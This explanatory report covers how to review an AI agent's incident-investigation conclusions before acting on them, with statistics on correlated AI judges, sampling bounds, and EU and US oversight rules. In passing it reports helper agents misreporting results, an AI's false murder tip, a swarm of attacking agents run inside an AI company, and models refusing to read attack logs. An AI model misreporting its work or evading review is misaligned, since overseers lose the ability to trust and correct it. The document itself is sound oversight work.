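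Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Nine judges count as nine independent judges only if their errors are unrelated. They count as about two if the correlation between their errors is 0.44, and as one if their errors are identical. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a way to grade an AI auditor's independence, cites Guneet Kohli's paper on panels of AI judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

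In a more direct test, *how good are slop vestigators* gave the logs of the Hugging Face attack to AI models from several developers and checked which of the known findings each model reached. OpenAI's models often recognised that a swarm of agents could be responsible, but they were less likely than the others to trace the swarm to a deployment inside an AI company, in this case OpenAI.

The researchers tested whether OpenAI's models were less likely to attribute the attack to OpenAI because it was their maker. They replaced "OpenAI" and "GPT" in the logs with "Anthropic" and "Claude", and changed the network addresses to match. OpenAI's models were also less likely to attribute the attack to Anthropic, so the more likely explanation is a habit these models share, such as caution about naming a company. Whatever the cause, a second OpenAI model reviewing the first one's conclusion would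 probably have left out the same finding.

Systems can also share a mistake because they search in the same way. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared five AI approaches to sorting security alerts on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attacks. All five missed the same 26 attacks. If their misses had been independent and equally frequent, each approach would have had to miss about 65% of the attacks for all five to miss 26. If each had missed 30%, all five would have missed fewer than one attack on average.

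Some attacks may be harder to detect than others, which would produce an overlap even if the systems share no fault. But AIDA, a new system the researchers built, passed 23 of the 26 attacks to a human analyst, so most of them were detectable.

Each of the five older approaches had at least one search that returned nothing in between 97 and 208 of the 225 attack investigations, compared with ten for AIDA. When the older approaches retrieved no records at all, they tended to dismiss the attack as harmless. AIDA always retrieved some records before reaching a final decision on an attack.

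If the agent in the log case searched the wrong dates and found no transfers, a second agent that repeated the search would also find none and confirm the report, even if it came from a different company and had an excellent record. The second agent could find the mistake only by writing its own search from the original question.

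## Reviewing a conclusion before acting on it

Suppose the company in the log case asks for a full incident report instead of a single page. The agent delivers a report containing 2,000 claims, ending with "The intruder took no customer data", and the company has to decide whether to notify its customers. At 15 minutes a claim, checking them all would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person.

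A reviewer can do something much shorter, in eight steps:

1. Name the decision and the few claims it rests on.
2. Keep the full transcript and the original records.
3. Trace each of those claims to its source.
4. Check a random sample of the other claims.
5. Have someone derive the key finding again without seeing the agent's answer.
6. Search for what the report left out.
7. Label what came from AI and how certain it is.
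8. Give a named person the time and authority to stop the action.

The support for these steps is uneven. Bono's trial is evidence for working without the agent's answer, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack showed what a random sample can reveal. Support for labels and the power to stop an action comes mainly from professional custom and from cases where they were missing or failed. The full sequence is a proposal based on evidence about its parts, which does not show how often the whole sequence would succeed.

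### Forty claims that decide

Suppose the company must notify its customers if the intruder copied their data. The reviewer identifies the statements in the report that would change the decision if they were false. There are 40, including the times of the intruder's first and last activity, the servers the intruder reached, the places where the company keeps customer data, and the periods the logs cover. The reviewer can check the commands the intruder mistyped later, since they don't affect the decision.

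The decision may depend on assumptions that are not in the report. If the agent took the server's timestamps to be in local time, it probably never wrote that down, yet every time in the report depends on it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Directive 203, governs written analysis in US intelligence agencies. Under it, analysts should state any assumption that a judgment depends on or that fills an important gap, and explain what follows if it is wrong. The reviewer of the log report can write down such assumptions and count them among the 40.

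In Wang, Feng and colleagues' study of research agents, experts found far more errors in the passages where agents settled on an answer than in their searches, which gives some support for starting here. The researchers did not test whether a reviewer can pick the right 40 claims out of 2,000. Two people who make separate lists and combine them are less likely to miss one of those claims.

### Records that outlast the decision

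Someone has to save the evidence before the review starts. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the inputs and outputs of every component, along with timestamps, the model's settings, the state of each tool and any errors it returned. In the log case, a search can come back empty because the database timed out. Without the error record, a reviewer may take the empty result to mean that nothing happened that night.

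The company also needs its own copy of the original logs. A transcript contains only what the agent looked at, so it doesn't show what was in a file the agent never opened.

Companies that host models may not keep transcripts for long. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. A customer with such an agreement has to save the transcript itself. Thirty days can be too short, since Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false murder tip. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records longer where an incident would be more likely or more severe. Their proposal is untested, but the Hugging Face investigation supports keeping records longer in general, because its findings changed substantially once the team had more of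 the transcripts.

### Tracing the forty

The reviewer traces each of the 40 claims to the tool call behind it and opens the original log at that point. At 15 minutes per claim, this takes ten hours. A helper agent's statement that it checked something doesn't count as a source, and neither does a log entry the intruder could have written.

The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested caught their helpers' misreported results by checking them, which suggests that tracing can find false facts. But these checks did not expose the faulty conclusions in the agents' papers. The reviewer should therefore also ask whether the record would look different if the claim were false. For example, normal outgoing traffic can't rule out a leaked customer file, because one small file would not noticeably change the traffic.

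Reviewers overlook errors too. If two of the 40 claims are false and a reviewer notices 70% of errors, the chance of catching both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If a second reviewer repeats the work separately, and the two overlook errors independently, the chance that at least one notices a given error rises to 91%, and the chance of catching both errors rises to 83%. The second review takes another ten hours, which seems reasonable when the 40 claims determine the conclusion.

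### What a clean sample proves

The reviewer draws 100 of the other 1,960 claims at random and checks them, which takes 25 hours. The draw should use a random-number generator, because people tend to pick claims that look interesting or easy, and letting the agent choose would be worse.

Suppose all 100 sampled claims turn out to be correct. If a share *p* of the report's claims is wrong, the chance of drawing 100 correct ones is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. The report could therefore still contain about 60 wrong claims. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for this calculation. If *n* checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

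The rule assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If the reviewer notices only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*).

| Claims sampled, with no error found | Hours | Upper bound if reviewers notice every error | Upper bound if they notice 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 6% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 25 | 3% | 4.3% |
| 300 | 75 | 1% | 1.4% |

The 70% is an assumption and may be too high. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw a wrong all-clear recognised the attack only 54% of the time. At that rate, the bound after 100 checks that found no errors would be 5.6%, or about 110 claims.

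To measure how well a reviewer catches errors, the company can alter 20 more claims, mix them into the sample without telling the reviewer which they are, and count how many the reviewer flags. Bono planted wrong verdicts in much the same way. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough: catching 14 would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Planted errors also need to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who easily spots an altered login time might never question the time zone.

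Even if the sample contains no errors, the reviewer still has to trace the 40 claims on the list. If 3% of all claims were wrong and the errors fell at random, the chance that all 40 were right would be 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%. The sample is more useful for testing the agent and the list. It may turn up a claim that should have been among the 40, or an error whose cause affects them. If a sampled login time is two hours off, for example, the reviewer has to correct it, find out why it was wrong, recheck every claim the same cause could have affected, and then draw a new sample.

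### The same question without the answer

The company's key finding is that no customer data left its systems. A second analyst should check this using the original logs, starting with a neutral question such as "What left the network during the break-in, and where did it go?" The analyst does not see the report or the agent's searches, and works out the hours of the break-in independently to avoid repeating a time-zone mistake.

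Bono's trial comes closest to testing this. Analysts without advice missed far fewer of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared than those with advice. But they were judging single emails. Investigating nine days of logs takes far longer and leaves more room for error, so the benefit there could be larger or smaller.

The analysts without advice also raised more false alarms. So when the second analyst disagrees with the agent, the company learns only that one of them is probably wrong. The analyst should write down an answer before reading the report, so that neither can adopt the other's view unnoticed. Then they look for the record on which the two accounts differ.

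If no analyst is free, a model from a different developer can do the review, provided it gets the same neutral question and the raw logs. Its agreement is weaker evidence than a person's if it searches the way the original agent did.

### Finding what the report left out

Tracing and sampling the report's claims cannot reveal what it omits, so the reviewer also needs a list, made from the company's systems, of the ways data could have left (a web upload, an email, a copy from the backup server) and the log that would record each one. Comparing this list with the tool calls shows that the agent never opened the backup server's logs, and checking the timestamps in each log reveals the 50-minute gap.

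When an agent's search finds nothing, it is worth testing whether the search works, because some alert-sorting systems have dismissed attacks after empty searches. Suppose an agent found no uploads from an intruder's account, but an employee is known to have uploaded a large file at three that morning. The reviewer repeats the search without limiting it to the intruder's account. If the employee's upload does not appear, the search would have missed an intruder's upload too. This test takes a few minutes and would catch errors such as a wrong time zone or a misspelled server name.

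The reviewer can also start from the logs instead of the report, by drawing 100 random entries from the hours of the break-in and checking whether the report accounts for them. Wijk and colleagues did something similar with messages between the attacking agents, and learned that they were missing most of the transcripts. That is one investigation with no comparison group, but it shows that sampling can expose a gap nobody had suspected. Sampling works only for large gaps. If one entry in 10,000 records the theft, a sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it.

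### Labels that survive copying

A notice that AI wrote something is not enough, as the incident at Meta suggests. A more useful label shows what somebody has checked. An article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, proposes marking each statement in an investigation as a lead, a hypothesis, a verified fact, a disputed fact or a conclusion. Four of the claims in the incident report might end up like this:

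| Claim | What the reviewer found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder's last activity was at 05:40 | The log shows activity until 07:15 | Error by the agent, corrected by a person |
| The backup server was not affected | The agent never opened its logs | Hypothesis from the agent, unchecked |
| The surviving network logs show no transfer of the customer file | A tested search finds none | Verified fact |
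| The intruder took no customer data | The network log has a 50-minute hole | Conclusion, not established |

ODNI gives analysts set terms for likelihood, each with a probability range. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95% and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. If the company writes that the intruder "likely" took nothing, it is accepting a chance of up to 45% that the intruder took customer data, a risk managers might reject if they saw it as a percentage.

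The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence, and forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The company could write: "It is unlikely that customer data left the network. Confidence in this judgment is low, because 50 minutes of the log are missing." The directive does not define levels of confidence, and according to the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, analysts and agencies have used the term inconsistently as a result. A company that uses "low" and "high" should write down what it means by them.

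These are conventions, and the directive includes no test results to support them. Labels can also disappear when someone reformats the report, as the signs of a chatbot's involvement did in the case of the Chinese ship. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts who substantially change the description of an intelligence source to indicate the change and explain why they made it. The same practice would help with AI rewrites. After the last rewrite, someone should compare the 40 claims and their labels with the version that people checked.

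### A person who can stop the action

The review is only useful if it ends before the company acts on the conclusion. One named person should decide whether the conclusion is good enough to act on, and only that person should be able to release the report for that purpose. The engineer at Meta had no chance to make that decision, whereas officials in the ship case called off the boarding just in time.

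Both cases suggest that reviewing a conclusion before acting on it is sensible, but neither tests whether it works. Reviewers with the authority to reject a conclusion also achieve little if they have no time to check it. Wijk and colleagues could have dropped any finding from their report, but they had no time to read some of their agents' analysis.

The company should decide in advance what to do if the review runs late. It could risk the mistake that is easier to correct, which here probably means warning customers whose data may be safe. Other actions don't need to wait for the review. For example, resetting the passwords that the agent listed as stolen does little harm even if half of them weren't stolen.

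### When the agent was minimally filtered

Most of the procedure stays the same for an agent that ran with few or no refusals. The decision to notify customers still depends on the same 40 claims, and the sampling calculations are the same however the model reached its answers. No measured difference in accuracy on long investigations justifies checking one kind of model less.

The record also needs to include how the model came to refuse less. If the model ran on the company's own machines, no provider has a backup copy of the transcript.

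Omissions are easier to find when the model is minimally filtered, because refusals leave fewer gaps. With an ordinary filtered model, the reviewer should start looking for omissions at the requests the filter blocked. Even verified defenders encounter some blocks, so every transcript is worth searching for them.

If a model's refusals have been removed, the reviewer should pay attention to its calculations and ignore how hesitant it sounds, since removing refusals can affect both tone and arithmetic. If any of the 40 claims is a total, such as the amount of data that left a server, a short script can recompute it.

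The second opinion may be harder to get, since a model may refuse to read the logs, as two did in Hall and Thompson's test. A company that plans to use a model for the second opinion should try it on old attack logs beforehand. An unaltered open-weight model is a good candidate, because the side effects of removing refusals would then affect only the first answer.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

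The Mondaq article makes the strongest case against this kind of review. It argues that checking a claim takes nearly as long as forming it, and that the work falls to senior people, so thorough checking uses up most of the time AI saves. It adds that an unsure junior colleague will hedge or ask, whereas an AI summary reads equally well where it is right and where it is wrong, so reviewers can't tell where to look. The article is a practitioner's opinion without data, but its argument is consistent with the 500 hours in the example. If people would have needed about as long to write the report themselves, checking every claim saves no time.

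The time needed to check a conclusion varies more than the article suggests. Wijk and colleagues' agent matched 93 of 100 messages to an exact tool call, and a person could open any of those calls in moments, but checking a claim that something did not happen can take days.

More importantly, the reviewer can tell which claims matter without knowing which are doubtful. In the example, reading the report to find the 40 might take six hours, tracing them ten, and the sample 25. If the second analyst needs two working days and the search for omissions one, the total comes to 65 hours, or 13% of the full check. The last two figures are guesses, but even if both doubled, the total would be less than a fifth of the full check. The Mondaq article takes a similar approach, requiring links to sources only for statements that affect legal privilege, disclosure or somebody's job. It also calls for the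 budget to list checking as a separate cost, which would help protect the 65 hours when a deadline approaches.

This reply holds only when the decision rests on a few claims. Suppose the agent had instead gone through staff records and accused 1,000 employees of misusing their access. Each of them could lose their job, so each accusation needs its own check, which at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours. Checking a sample of 100 and finding no errors would not be enough, because 30 or so innocent people might still be on the list. Here the objection is largely right. AI may still have saved time by narrowing down whom to look at, but the company cannot count the time for checking as saved.

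### European rules

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, *Article 14* (European Commission), requires companies that provide a high-risk AI system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

The rule does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it takes effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties.

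Even then, Article 14 would probably not cover a company's analysis of its own logs, though it would cover some police work. According to the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* guidance, a system that police use to judge whether digital evidence is authentic is high-risk. Systems that recover data or detect patterns are not, and those that merely sort documents for a later assessment can be exempt. This distinction resembles the advice to use AI for leads and leave findings to people, and it has the same weakness, since a sorting error can hide a crucial document.

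Knowing about automation bias also does little to prevent it. Bono's advised analysts knew that some all-clears were wrong, yet still accepted many of those. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper from 2025, criticises the Act for concentrating on providers, because a system's design and the setting where people use it can both cause the bias. If an employer allows only two minutes per case, no manual is likely to undo all the automation bias that results.

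Article 14 is much stricter about identifying people by face or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is close to having a second reviewer trace the 40 claims, although the article doesn't require the two people to judge for themselves before seeing the system's match. The article also allows an exception for police and border authorities where the requirement is considered disproportionate under the law, although these authorities can jail someone because of a mistaken match.

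The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough in the case of the murder tip. The article does not list time to do the checking, though "support" could include it.

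### American intelligence and military rules

ODNI's directive is closer to the procedure, although it does not mention AI. Besides stating assumptions and likelihoods, analysts should identify important gaps, describe how good their sources are and consider other explanations. For the incident report, another explanation is that the intruder copied the customer file during the missing 50 minutes. The directive also encourages analysts to summarize which sources matter most to the key judgments, which would give a reviewer much of the list of 40.

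The directive does not require a check before anyone acts on a report. Agencies must regularly evaluate their reports against the standards, but they don't have to derive a conclusion a second time or check a random sample of claims, and the directive names nobody who can hold a report back. Its requirement that analysts identify their sources and methods seems to cover the use of a chatbot. It is unclear whether the directive applied to the Special Operations Command analyst who wrote about the Chinese ship.

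KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The Pentagon set out six principles for AI in a non-binding memo in 2021, including oversight, verification and monitoring. The auditors surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten approved posts.

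A source familiar with military policy told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. An order to involve a human does not specify which claims that person should check or when they should refuse.

Casey and colleagues argue that forensic examiners have a duty to validate, but they do not specify a method. A court could agree with them and still not know how many of an examiner's 2,000 claims anyone had looked at.

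MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports on Pentagon purchasing guidance under which language models should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. If the department gives written notice of an output that seems to break these rules, the contractor has 15 business days to respond. The officials who rechecked the ship report had far less time because planes were already in the air.
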